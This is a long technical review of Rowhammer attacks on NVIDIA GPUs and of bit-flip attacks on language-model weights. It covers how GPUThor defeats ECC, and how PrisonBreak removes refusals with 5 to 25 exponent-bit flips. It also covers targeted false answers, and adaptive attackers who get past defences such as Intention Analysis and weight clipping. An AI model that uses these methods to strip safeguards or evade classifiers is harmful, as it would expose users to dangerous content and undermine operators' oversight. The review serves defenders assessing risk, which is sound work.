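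GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on, because the GPU must still be able to write to the host memory where it exchanges messages with its driver, the program through which the operating system controls the card. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used values from these messages without checking them. By forging one such value, they made the driver overwrite memory belonging to the core of the operating system, and then obtained root access. They assumed that the attacker had already learned certain memory addresses by other means. The weakness in the driver is more widespread than the weakness in the memory, because the same method also worked on two other GPU models that produced no real bit flips, when the researchers simulated the initial flip.

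Turning ECC on would have stopped all of these attacks, because they relied on isolated flips that the memory controller could correct. GPUThor changed this by producing far more flips on the same hardware.

| Attack | Flips per bank on an RTX A6000, ECC off | Control of the host | Works with ECC on | Works with the IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 2 | Not attempted | No | Not relevant |
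| GeForge (2026) | 2.2 | Yes | No | No |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 5.6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 94.8 | Yes | No | No |
| GPUThor (2026) | 14,311 | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a silent error |

### What GPUThor did to error correction

For GPUThor, Lin and colleagues worked out when the card's TRR acts and how to hammer the important rows harder between those times. They tested four banks on each of four NVIDIA Ampere cards, with ECC off. They found from about 72,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the RTX A4000 to 377,000 on the A5000. The strongest published attack on the DDR4 memory of ordinary computers reached about 550,000.

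More flips also means more flips close together, which is what defeats ECC. If $N$ flips fell at random on a bank with $M$ protected blocks, one would expect roughly

$$\frac{N^2}{2M} \text{ blocks with two flips and } \frac{N^3}{6M^2} \text{ with three.}$$

Ten times as many flips would give a hundred times as many double errors and a thousand times as many triple errors. The A5000 averaged 23,597 flips per bank, and each bank holds about 4.2 million 16-byte blocks, so this estimate predicts 66 double errors per bank. The researchers counted 77. The estimate also predicts one triple error for every eight banks, and they found two in four banks. ECC seemed sufficient in 2025 because the attacks were weak. With GPUHammer's two flips per bank, a double error would have been extremely unlikely.

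These counts come from tests with ECC off. The researchers could turn ECC on only for the A6000, which they owned, because the cloud company that rented them the other cards didn't offer the option. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the attack gained root access on all four models with ECC enabled, but the paper demonstrates this only on the A6000.

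With ECC on, the attack caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one case of silent data corruption across four banks of that card. An attacker could exploit both kinds of error.

- After the silent error, the attacker's program carried on as if nothing had happened. The researchers could then continue as in GPUBreach and gain root access with both ECC and the IOMMU on.
- After an uncorrectable error, the driver shuts down everything running on the GPU, but only after about 10 milliseconds. Until then the attacker's program can use the corrupted page table. Taking over the host needs less than 1 millisecond if the IOMMU is off. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in suitable places.

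In the second case, ECC detects the attack, but the response comes too late to prevent it. A faster shutdown might prevent this attack, but it wouldn't help against silent errors.

The most important result, root access with both protections on, depends on a single silent error on a single card. Four banks are only about 1% of an A6000's memory, so a whole card could contain dozens of usable silent errors, but one error is too few to extrapolate from confidently. The researchers also demonstrated the exploits with ECC on in a setting with no other users, where they could predict how the driver would place data in memory. Whether the exploits would work on a busy shared card is unknown.

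ECC also made the attack much slower. Without it, finding a usable flip and taking over the host took 1.1 minutes on the A6000. With ECC on, the search took about four days and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

Crashing the card is easier than taking it over. The A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour during the tests, and on this generation of cards each one stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the card. Assuming each recovery takes 0.3 hours, the researchers estimate that a persistent attacker could keep a machine out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. The GPU also replaces the affected row with a spare after each such error, but each bank has only eight. On the ninth error, which came within 18 hours, the card marked itself as defective.

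ECC remains a strong defence against flipping a model's weights directly. The jailbreak that Coalson and colleagues demonstrated needs up to 25 bit flips at chosen positions, and with ECC on, each would have to be a silent error in the right place. But an attacker who controls the page tables can overwrite the weights with ordinary writes, which ECC doesn't distinguish from legitimate ones.

### Which machines are exposed

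The attacker has to run a program on the GPU, so the most exposed systems are those where strangers take turns using one card, as some cloud services allow. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

A single-user workstation is also exposed if its user runs untrusted code. The attacker then targets the host rather than another customer's data.

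| Hardware | What tests have found | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 (GDDR6) | Many flips; root access with ECC on, shown on the A6000 | How common silent errors are |
| RTX 3060 (GDDR6) | 1,171 flips and a root shell, reported for GeForge | Results with the stronger GPUThor method |
| A10, RTX 3080 laptop, L4, L40 and RTX Ada workstation cards (GDDR6); RTX 4090 (GDDR6X) | No flips with GPUThor | Whether a better method would work |
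| A30 and A100 servers (HBM) | No flips with GPUThor on the A30 or GPUHammer on the A100 | The same question, for the servers that matter most to AI companies |
| Cards with GDDR7 or HBM3 | Not tested in the GPUHammer or GPUThor studies | How well their additional on-chip ECC holds up |

The cards without flips are mostly newer, but the A10 and the RTX 3080 belong to the same generation as the vulnerable ones, so age alone doesn't explain the difference. GPUThor tested only 1 GB of memory on each of these cards. The A6000 went from 2 flips per bank to more than 14,000 in about a year because the attack improved, so a card that resists the current attack may not resist a later one.

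Large AI models mostly run on servers with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Tests so far are reassuring about these servers but don't show that their memory is immune. GPUHammer cites laboratory tests in which bits flipped after about 20,000 activations in HBM2 chips connected directly to special equipment. Attacks on HBM may need a different method to get past its TRR, or ECC inside the chip may be hiding single flips.

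NVIDIA also describes protections in its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell generations that keep a memory error from affecting other applications. According to the GPUThor paper, NVIDIA's server cards from the A100 onwards have these protections, which make the cards harder to crash. But the protections depend on detecting the error first, so they wouldn't stop an attacker who caused an undetected error.

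There is little evidence on edge devices, such as robots, cameras and phones that run models locally. Slashdot's *NVIDIA Warns Its High-End GPUs May Be Vulnerable to Rowhammer Attacks* lists NVIDIA's Jetson line of small computers among the products in the company's 2025 notice, but that doesn't mean anyone has attacked them. On phones, an earlier attack used the built-in GPU to flip bits in the memory it shared with the main processor. Edge devices rarely have several tenants, so an attacker would first have to get a malicious program installed.

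Neither these papers nor the advisories that followed them describe a Rowhammer attack on a GPU outside a laboratory. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because a silent error caused by a successful attack looks like a routine correction in the logs. The code for GPUHammer and GPUBreach is public, and The Next Web reports that the code for GPUThor will follow on 15 November 2026. Its release will make the attack easier to test on other cards and easier to misuse.

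### What operators can do, and what it costs

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to enable system-level ECC, as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing resources for research, NVIDIA's August 2026 notice also advises customers to combine ECC with the IOMMU, monitor memory errors, review how users share GPUs, and choose data-centre products where security matters most. OSG warns its members not to rely on ECC alone and says that a driver update won't fully solve the problem.

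ECC is still the obvious first step. It slowed machine-learning workloads by 3% to 10% in Lin and colleagues' GPUHammer tests, and it takes up about 6% of the memory, or 3 GB on an A6000. For an operator whose model only just fits on the card, the lost memory may matter more than the lost speed. Without ECC, however, a takeover that needs days of preparation needs about a minute.

The IOMMU protects the host but not the weights in GPU memory. According to OSG, NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the demonstrated takeover of the host. "Limit" is more accurate, because the IOMMU blocks the route that uses uncorrectable errors, which are fairly common, but not the one that uses silent errors. The second route also depends on the driver accepting the GPU's messages without checking them. NVIDIA could close it by adding those checks in software, as the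 GPUBreach paper recommends, but bits would still flip.

Giving each customer a whole card prevents one tenant from flipping another's data. This is probably the most dependable protection for a hosted model, but it is expensive because cloud companies share cards to sell their idle time. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, a possible compromise, divides a card's memory so that tenants use different banks, which should stop one from hammering another's weights. But page-table attacks start from the attacker's own memory, and the GPUBreach researchers list their attack's effect under this feature as unknown.

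Monitoring takes few resources and could expose a GPUThor attack in preparation. Weak cells differ from card to card, so the attacker has to search for them on the target card itself. With ECC on, that search takes days and should produce many corrected errors. An operator who investigates a sudden rise in these errors could catch the attacker before the takeover. However, Lin and colleagues found that NVIDIA's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrected errors and then almost stops rising, so a high total is a poor guide to current activity. Nobody has yet published a test of such monitoring against an attacker who tries to stay below the alarm threshold.

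NVIDIA could also change its driver to keep page tables in a separate part of memory, away from anything a user's program can hammer. This would make all page-table attacks much harder on cards already in use, although attackers could still flip bits in the weights directly. The GPUBreach paper also proposes restricting the small memory pages that the attack needs, but this could make some transfers between the host and the GPU up to 256 times slower.

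More complete remedies need new hardware, so operators can't add them to the cards they already own. Stronger codes such as Chipkill, which was designed to survive the failure of a whole memory chip, can handle more flips per block but need more check bits and memory traffic. Cryptographic checksums on page tables would expose a tampered entry however many bits had changed. With per-row activation counting (PRAC), the memory counts how often programs activate each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before any cell can flip. The DDR5 standard for ordinary computer memory already includes PRAC. Some GDDR6X chips have a simpler scheme called refresh management, which may be why the RTX 4090 showed no flips. How much these schemes would slow down a GPU is unknown.

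## What can a few flipped bits make a language model do?

Published attacks that flip bits in a language model's weights have had four aims: to make the model worse at everything, to remove its refusals, to make it give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question, and to make its answers longer and so more expensive. How many flips are needed and who would notice depend on the aim. In most of the studies, researchers changed the bits in software, which shows what a flip would do but not whether an attacker could cause it on a real machine.

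### Making the model worse at everything

Random flips are an inefficient way to break a model. In each of 500 trials, *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped 0.03% of the weight bits, or roughly 200,000 bits, in OPT-125M, a small model stored as eight-bit integers. Most trials left the model's predictions close to normal, but 26 ruined them.

An attacker who chooses which bits to flip needs far fewer. *TFL* compares several earlier attacks. One of them, SBFA, reduced Qwen3-8B's scores on reading comprehension and school mathematics to 2% or less with a single flip. A model damaged this way often writes nonsense, which users would soon report. *SilentStriker*, which is designed to produce fluent but wrong answers, used 50 flips in the same comparison and left Qwen3-8B with at most 11% on three tests. Users might not notice the wrong answers for a while, but an operator who ran any of the three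 tests would see the drop.

In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) used five methods to pick 64 bits per method in each of three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They converted the affected weights to eight-bit integers, then flipped one bit in software, tested the model, and restored the bit before flipping the next. With one method, 62 of the 64 bits in Mistral-7B cut accuracy on a multiple-choice test by at least half, while none of the 64 in Gemma-2-2B cut it by even a tenth.

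Many of the damaging flips made the model give the same output to most questions, often a line break or a blank. Users would notice this at once, but a benchmark score may not show it. In Llama-2-7B, 63 of the 64 bits from the same method lowered accuracy by between a tenth and a half. The unmodified model scored only 47%, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model that has lost half its accuracy may do no better than chance. For 60 of these bits, at least 90% of the model's preferred outputs weren't one of the four answer letters. The test presumably compares only the model's scores for those letters, so blank answers don't show up in the result.

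The most dramatic claims come from Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* They studied models saved in the .gguf format, which packs a compressed model into one file for use on ordinary computers. They picked 15 bits to flip, five for each of three effects, and report factual or logical errors in 85.6% of samples, weaker reasoning in 78.3% and harmful content in 91.2%. In one demonstration, the model answered an ordinary question by saying that humans should be exterminated.

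These figures warrant caution. Flipping bits in the harmful group reduced average accuracy to 5%, compared with 57% for random flips. A model that inaccurate may produce alarming sentences, but it probably can't give useful help with a harmful task. The paper is also inconsistent. It describes the tests as single flips but mentions 500-bit units, and it attributes the worst loss of reasoning to one part of the model in the text and another in the table.

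Yan and colleagues also claim to have flipped a chosen bit in a running model with 1.5 billion parameters through real memory faults. They say the attack took as little as 31.7 seconds and reduced accuracy from 73.5% to zero. But they report only 464 memory accesses per second, or about 30 per typical 64-millisecond refresh period, while other researchers have needed thousands. The figure may count something other than single accesses, but the result is weak evidence that the attack works on real hardware until another team reproduces it.

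### Removing refusals

Removing a model's refusals is harder than breaking the model, because the rest of it has to keep working. PrisonBreak, by Coalson and colleagues, is the most thorough demonstration. They tested ten open models from five families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters in half precision. When they assumed that any bit could flip, 5 to 25 flips per model gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 80% to 98%, averaging 89.6%. Accuracy on a set of general tests fell by an average of 2.3 points. A version that did not try to preserve the model's other abilities lowered accuracy by 15.5 points.

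In Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate rose sharply at the sixth flip, reached 62.9% after ten and ended at 86.8% after 25. Larger models were no harder to attack than smaller ones, but the training method made some difference. The Vicuna models, whose developers used only supervised fine-tuning, needed 5 to 20 flips. The other models, whose developers also trained them on preferences between answers, needed 13 to 25, a small gain for a much more expensive training process.

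The researchers then carried out the attack with real Rowhammer flips on an RTX A6000. They found ten weak cells in eight banks of its memory and used the only two that could change the top exponent bit of a half-precision weight from 0 to 1. The attack could still change about 20 weights per model because of memory swapping, in which the platform moves an idle model's data to the host's memory and later loads it back. Each reload gave the attacker a chance to place a different weight on the same weak cell.

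| Model | Weights changed | ASR | Change in average accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B v1.3 | 19 | 91.2% | −2.5 |
| Tulu3-8B | 20 | 81.1% | −2.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 20 | 77.4% | −2.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25 | 70.4% | −6.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24 | 69.2% | −2.4 |

Accuracy fell by 3.3 points on average. The attack success rate ranged from 69% to 91%, somewhat lower than in the software tests, but the attack worked on all five models.

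As before, the attacker and the victim took turns on one GPU, ECC was off, and the attacker knew the model's weights. The attack also needs memory swapping and a memory manager that immediately gives freed memory to the next program that requests it.

An operator can change several of these conditions. ECC would correct isolated flips like the ones used here, although the later GPUThor attack by Lin and colleagues can exploit GPUs with ECC enabled. Without swapping, an attacker with two weak cells could change only two weights, too few to have much effect on Llama-2-7B in the software test.

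Keeping the weights secret helps only if the model isn't closely related to a public one. In the transfer tests mentioned earlier, flips chosen on one model had attack success rates of 70.4% and 49.1% on two close relatives, but under 20% on two more distant models. Accuracy fell by less than two points or not at all in all four cases, so a failed attempt might go unnoticed. A company that adapts an open model and keeps the result private is therefore only partly protected.

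*Invisible Hands* (2025) presents an attack meant to work without knowledge of the weights. When Wang and colleagues adapted its selection method to single flips, 63 of the 64 bits it selected in Mistral-7B each cut accuracy by less than a tenth. This suggests that the method's individual bit choices are weak, though it isn't a fair test of the whole attack, which flips several bits together.

### Why exponent bits matter, and why the model stays useful

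An attacker with 25 flips to spend among billions of weights needs each one to make a large difference. A mantissa flip does too little, whereas flipping the top exponent bit, as shown earlier, multiplies a typical half-precision weight by 65,536. The next exponent bit changes the exponent by 8, so it multiplies or divides the weight by $2^8 = 256$. For example,

$$0.005 = 1.28 \times 2^{-8} \;\longrightarrow\; 1.28 \times 2^{0} = 1.28 .$$

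Of the bits that Coalson and colleagues selected in their software tests, 31.5% were top exponent bits and 64% were second-highest exponent bits. The second-highest bits were more common because flipping one still has a large effect but does less damage to the model's writing.

This careful selection is one reason why a model can lose its refusals and remain useful. The attack leaves all but a few weights untouched, and the researchers rejected flips that made ordinary text noticeably worse. They also looked for changes in the model's activations. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests:

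$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}} .$$

A model normally refuses when its activations point strongly in the refusal direction, and some attacks work by removing that direction. But in Vicuna-13B, the refusal direction was nearly as strong after the bit flips as before. In Qwen2-7B, harmful requests still produced a separate cluster of activations. The models apparently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but answered the harmful ones anyway. The researchers suggest that the flips strengthen the tendency to respond, which fits their finding that many flips fell in parts of the model that shape the response. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

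The bit flips also lowered scores on school mathematics, by 5.6 points on average in the software tests and by 12 points in Llama-2-13B. A user with ordinary questions would probably notice nothing, or at most a few more mistakes in arithmetic, but the model would answer harmful requests it used to refuse. The operator could easily overlook a drop of two or three points on a general benchmark, and would need to test whether the model still refuses harmful requests to see the change.

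### Giving a chosen wrong answer

A targeted attack has to change one answer and leave the others unchanged. *TFL* tried this with two questions: who was the first president of the United States, and which mountain is the highest in the world. The attack needed between 3 and 14 flips on three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. In the eight-bit version of Qwen3-8B, four flips made the model name William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, and Mount Chimborazo in Ecuador.

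Plausible falsehoods needed fewer flips than absurd ones. In tests on Qwen3-8B, making the model answer "Harrison" took one flip, whereas "Sakiko", a Japanese name unrelated to the question, took eight. Making the model give two unrelated answers took 32 flips and reduced its reading comprehension score to 52%, compared with 76% when both answers were plausible. Users are also less likely to question a plausible falsehood.

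The results in *TFL* suggest a substantial loss of factual knowledge, although the paper describes the side effects as small. After TFL's flips, the eight-bit versions of the three attacked models scored between 36% and 52% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. In the same comparison, the models scored between 61% and 71% after PrisonBreak's flips, so the unmodified models presumably score at least that well. The comparison is rough because some of the figures seem to come from another paper's tests. Even so, TFL's flips probably affect many answers besides the two that the attacker chose.

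This kind of attack would be the hardest for users to notice, because people usually don't know the answer to a question they ask, and the model would handle most of their other requests normally. An operator might see the damage in a general-knowledge test but miss it in a mathematics test, where Qwen3-8B still scored 81%. The danger also depends on how well the method works beyond these two questions. To mislead many people, the false answer would have to persist when users word the question differently, but *TFL* reports no test of this.

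The researchers also describe a Rowhammer set-up with modules of DDR3, an old type of computer memory. They found almost 5.5 million flippable bits in these modules, but don't give separate results for models attacked through this set-up.

### Making answers longer

A model stops writing when it picks an end marker, so an attacker who makes that marker less likely can make every answer longer. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BitHydra*, did this by changing only the weights that set the marker's score. At each step, a model gives token $i$ the score $W_i \cdot h$, where $h$ represents the text so far and $W_i$ is a row of weights for that token. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

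$$P(i) = \frac{e^{W_i \cdot h}}{\sum_k e^{W_k \cdot h}} .$$

The ratio between two ordinary tokens is

$$\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = e^{(W_i - W_j)\cdot h},$$

which doesn't depend on the end marker's weights. The model therefore chooses between ordinary words exactly as it did before, but rarely stops.

Yan and colleagues tested ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion parameters on 100 ordinary prompts and limited each answer to 2,048 tokens. With one to four bit flips per model, between 90% and 100% of answers ran to the limit. In Llama-3-8B, a single flip increased the average answer from 260 tokens to 2,048. The main experiments changed the bits in software.

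Attackers can also lengthen answers with crafted prompts, but then they pay for the extra text themselves, whereas a flipped bit affects every customer. Users would see rambling answers, long waits and, if they pay by the token, higher bills. An operator would see an unusual number of answers stopping at the length limit. Some of the overlong answers also revealed system prompts or other hidden text, which could matter more to the operator than the computing cost.

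*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* describes an attack with the same aim on mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them. Some experts are much more active when an answer is about to end. Flipping bits in the router's weights can steer tokens away from those experts, so the answer continues.

The paper's headline figure, a 5,912% average increase in answer length, comes from switching experts off by hand, not from flipping bits. The researchers tried bit flips on four of their six models. The percentage also looks large because many normal answers were very short. The main tests limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so an answer could grow that much only if it normally had about 17 tokens or fewer. The percentage increase would be much smaller for a customer who normally gets longer answers.

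An attacker can also make a service slower without changing its answers. *JITterFlip* (2026) used real Rowhammer faults in ordinary computer memory to flip one bit in the code that controls a model on the GPU. The model produced the same tokens, but the time per request rose from about 1 second to between 76 and 107 seconds. Users would notice the delay but see no sign of tampering in the text. The weights stay the same, so this isn't a parameter-level attack.

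### Real faults, larger models and other formats

| Study | Aim | Bits changed | How the bits changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalson and colleagues | Remove refusals | 5 to 25 | Software for ten models; real faults in GPU memory for five |
| *TFL* | Chosen wrong answers | 3 to 14 | Rowhammer set-up described, but no separate results |
| *BitHydra* | Longer answers | 1 to 4 | Software in the main experiments |
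| *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* | Longer answers | A few per expert | Software, and experts switched off by hand |
| Wang and colleagues | General degradation | 1 | Software |
| Yan and colleagues (.gguf files) | Several kinds of failure | 1 | Real faults claimed, but not convincingly documented |
| *JITterFlip* | Slower service | 1, in code | Real faults in ordinary computer memory |

PrisonBreak is therefore the only one of these attacks to have changed chosen weights in a language model through well-documented faults in GPU memory. The largest model it changed this way had 13 billion parameters. In software tests, many other effects needed fewer flips than PrisonBreak did, so they should be easier to achieve on real hardware. But an attacker would still need a weak memory cell that flips in the right direction and a way to place the right weight in it.

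Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model against carefully chosen flips. PrisonBreak worked as well on models with 70 billion parameters as on small ones, at least when the flips were made in software, and the largest model in the *Groundhog* tests had 80 billion. None of these studies attacked anything larger. The biggest commercial models usually run on servers with high-bandwidth memory, and the GPU attacks published so far have not produced flips in that type of memory.

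Quantisation, which stores weights in fewer bits to save memory, is not a reliable defence against bit flips. An eight-bit integer has no exponent, so a single flip can't make it thousands of times larger. PrisonBreak reached an ASR of only 36.5% on an eight-bit version of Vicuna-7B, compared with 89% to 93% on the floating-point versions, and the unmodified eight-bit model already answered 12% of the harmful requests. But Coalson and colleagues designed PrisonBreak for floating-point weights, and *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) develops an attack specifically for quantised models. *TFL* needed about as many flips in eight-bit models as in 16-bit ones: 13 compared with 14 for Llama 3.1, 4 compared with 3 for Qwen3, and 7 in both versions of the DeepSeek model.

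Mixture-of-experts models don't appear to be safer either. *BitHydra* tested one, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and two flips made 98% of its answers run to the length limit. Coalson and colleagues didn't test any, so it is unclear how many flips would remove such a model's refusals. *Groundhog* cites earlier work in which safe behaviour depended strongly on particular experts. If that is generally true, the router would be an obvious target.

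## Do jailbreak defences still work once the weights have been changed?

Defences against jailbreaks usually assume that an attacker can change the prompt but not the model. Bit flips change the model itself, so a user can then ask a forbidden question in plain words and get an answer. In the PrisonBreak paper, Coalson and colleagues tested four defences after flipping bits in software to remove the models' refusals. Three of the defences lowered the attack success rate (ASR), two of them to about the level of an untouched model, but these reductions did not hold when the attacker planned for the defences.

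All four defences work on or through the tampered model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI also run separate classifiers, but nobody seems to have published a test of one paired with a model whose bits have been flipped. There is good reason to expect these classifiers to stay fairly effective against harmful requests, but much less reason to expect them to help with other kinds of tampering.

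### Four defences and an attacker who expects them

Two of the defences come from research on prompt jailbreaks. Intention Analysis adds an instruction to every request, telling the model to work out what the user wants before it answers. SafeDecoding fine-tunes a second version of the model to be more cautious, then uses it to make safer tokens more likely as the original model writes.

The other two defences limit the damage from faulty values. Weight clipping, described earlier, forces every weight back into its layer's original range. Ranger does much the same to activations. The researchers ran ordinary instructions through the model, noted the range of each block's outputs, and cut off any values outside it.

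| Defence | What it acts on | ASR without it | ASR with it | ASR with it, adaptive attacker | What the adaptive attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention Analysis | Prompt | 88.9% | 7.8% | 88.7% | The added instruction |
| SafeDecoding | Token probabilities | 88.9% | 41.5% | 86.0% | The more cautious version of the model |
| Weight clipping | Weights | 87.2% | 9.6% | 70.2% | The permitted range in each layer |
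| Ranger | Activations | 87.2% | 87.2% | Not tested | |

Each figure is an average over three models. The undefended rates differ because the researchers tested the first two defences on a different set of models from the last two.

Intention Analysis looked best at first, bringing the ASR slightly below the 8.6% of requests that the same three models answered before any bits were flipped. The researchers think the added instruction changes the prompt so much that flips chosen for ordinary prompts lose their effect. When they repeated the search for bits with the instruction included, they found other flips that worked almost as well as the original ones had without the defence. Intention Analysis had therefore succeeded mainly because the attacker didn't expect it. An operator could keep the wording secret, but the researchers didn't test how closely an attacker would have to guess it, and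 hidden instructions sometimes leak.

SafeDecoding was less consistent, even against an unprepared attacker. The ASR was 11% in Llama-3-8B but 73% in Llama-2-7B, which the researchers attribute to differences in how robust the more cautious version of each model used by SafeDecoding was. These versions were publicly available. An operator who trained a private one would be harder to attack, though perhaps not by much, since bit flips chosen on one model often work on a closely related model.

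Ranger failed because language models normally produce some very large activations. These made its permitted range so wide that the tampered models' activations rarely, if ever, fell outside it.

Weight clipping held up best, although an adaptive attacker still achieved a success rate of 64% on Llama-2-7B and 79% on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 80.5% on Qwen2-1.5B without a defence. This attacker can calculate the permitted ranges from the weights, which the search already requires, and choose bit flips that stay within them. For example, flipping the second-highest exponent bit of 0.0005 gives 0.128, which would be within the range of many layers.

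Weight clipping may work better on real hardware than in these software tests. The two weak memory cells in the attack on a real GPU could only change the top exponent bit from 0 to 1. This adds 16 to a stored exponent that is offset by 15, so any weight that remains a usable number ends up with a magnitude of at least

$$2^{16-15} = 2 .$$

If all the original weights in a layer lie between −2 and 2, clipping would catch every such flip. An attacker with only those two cells would need to find layers with larger weights. But operators can't assume weak cells are scarce, because the later GPUThor attack found far more of them on the same type of card with ECC off.

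An attacker can look for bit flips that work despite any of these defences. The search tries possible flips and keeps those that make harmful answers more likely. If a defence changes the prompt, the weights or the token probabilities, the attacker can run the search with the defence switched on. This takes more computing time, but the attacker can do it in advance.

Relying on a tampered model to check its own responses is also risky. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that models could no longer reliably detect their own refusals after abliteration, an edit to their activations that suppresses refusals.

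### Why a separate classifier should still help

An input filter with its own weights calculates its score from the request. Flipping bits in the guarded model changes neither the filter nor the request, so the score stays the same. An output classifier judges the text of an answer, and this text is no less harmful because a flipped bit produced it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that guard models, as such classifiers are often called, remain useful in deployment but can't prevent changes to the weights. (An attacker who controls the whole machine could tamper with the classifier too.)

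Tampering can make harmful requests easier to filter, because users no longer need to disguise them. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested two open guard models on 100 plainly worded harmful requests. WildGuard blocked all 100 and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81. When the researchers encoded the requests, for example as a programming exercise, WildGuard blocked only 28 to 30. WildGuard also seems to have blocked about 13% of ordinary harmless requests.

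Coalson and colleagues describe their attack as naturally resistant to defences that detect changes in the input. This is true of filters that look for strange text, such as the meaningless strings that some jailbreaks append to a question, because the attacker can make the request in plain words. But a filter that judges what the user is asking for should still block a request for bomb-making instructions.

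The paper also describes separate models that detect harmful outputs as effective but expensive, but it doesn't test any. Its results indirectly hint that they would help. The researchers calculated the ASR with a separate classifier, which flagged 138 of the 159 answers from the tampered Llama-2-7B. An operator using the same classifier as an output monitor would have blocked every answer that counted as a success. This reasoning is circular, because the test can't reveal harmful answers that the classifier missed. Still, the result suggests that the flips didn't make harmful answers unrecognisable to the classifier.

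Pixtral-12B is a better comparison because it never refused reliably. When Zhang and colleagues sent it harmful requests as text inside images, 60% of the attacks succeeded. A guard model that could read images reduced this to 2%. Two text-only guards left it at 59% and 61%, because they received only a fixed sentence telling the model to answer the question in the image. A separate guard can evidently replace most of a model's missing refusals if it can read everything the model reads.

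*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared seven safeguards against jailbreaks written in fluent language. A separate guard model with 8 billion parameters reduced attack success from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards had no clear effect, including an added prompt that encouraged refusal. This supports keeping the guard separate from the model it protects, but the tests covered only prompt attacks on a model whose weights had not been changed.

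Anthropic's 2025 comparison of safety training and classifiers (Sharma et al.) is less informative here because it apparently added the classifiers only to the safety-trained model. The harmful examples in the classifiers' training data came from a model without safety training, which is more encouraging because a model that has lost its refusals would probably write similar answers.

### Where the protection runs out

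A user whose plain request to a tampered model is blocked can still disguise it, and the disguise then has to get past only the classifiers. With an intact model, it also has to get past the model's own refusals. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with encoded requests, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 and the models themselves refused another 34 to 44. If bit flips removed those refusals, the combined system would stop about 30 of every 100 instead of 62 to 74.

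The remaining protection depends on the guard model and the disguise. *Poly-Guard* (2025) disguised requests that five guard models had all flagged when plainly worded. WildGuard missed 19.8% of the disguised requests on average, two other guards missed more than 60%, and one version of Granite Guardian missed more than 90%.

Even for plain requests, losing the model's refusals puts far more pressure on the output classifier. If $N$ harmful requests get past the input filter, the model answers a share $p$ of them, and the output classifier misses a share $m$ of the harmful answers, then users receive

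$$N \times p \times m$$

harmful answers. In the software test on Llama-2-7B, bit flips raised $p$ from 1.3% to 86.8%, or from 2 of the 159 test requests to 138. The output classifier would therefore have to catch 69 times as many harmful answers, and if $m$ stayed the same, 69 times as many would reach users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 such requests get through and the classifier misses 5% of harmful answers. The intact model would deliver about 6 harmful answers and the tampered one about 434.

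The factor of 69 is imprecise because it depends on just two answers from the intact model. The factor was lower for the other nine models, between 5 and 27, mostly because they had answered more harmful requests to begin with.

The assumption that $m$ stays the same could be wrong in either direction. The output classifier would probably catch a straightforward answer to a plain question more often than the answers jailbreaks usually produce, which would lower the miss rate. But an attacker who knew the classifier might look for flips that make the model phrase harmful answers in ways the classifier tends to miss, which would raise it. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it is unclear whether a few dozen flips could control how a model words its answers as well as whether it answers.

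Some tampering produces no harmful content. When *TFL* made a model name the wrong first president of the United States, both the question and the answer would have passed any filter for dangerous material. A monitor could catch the error only if it had the right answer to compare against. Filters for dangerous material would also miss attacks that make answers longer or generally less accurate.

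Agents, which use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, can have a similar problem. The attack in *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) takes effect when a trigger appears naturally in a prompt or at an intermediate step. It succeeded at least 90% of the time against every defence the paper tested. If neither the trigger nor the resulting action looks dangerous, a content filter has nothing to flag.

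### Probes on a tampered model

A linear probe is only partly separate from the guarded model, because it reads activations that bit flips can change.

Activation tests by Coalson and colleagues give some hope that a probe would still work after bit flips, because the tampered models' activations still seemed to differ between harmful and harmless requests. In Vicuna-13B, a prompt jailbreak that appends optimised text weakened the refusal direction more than the bit flips did, and an attack that edits billions of weights removed it. In Qwen2-7B, the appended text also made the activations for harmful and harmless requests look alike, but the bit flips did not. A probe might therefore cope better with bit flips than with some prompt jailbreaks.

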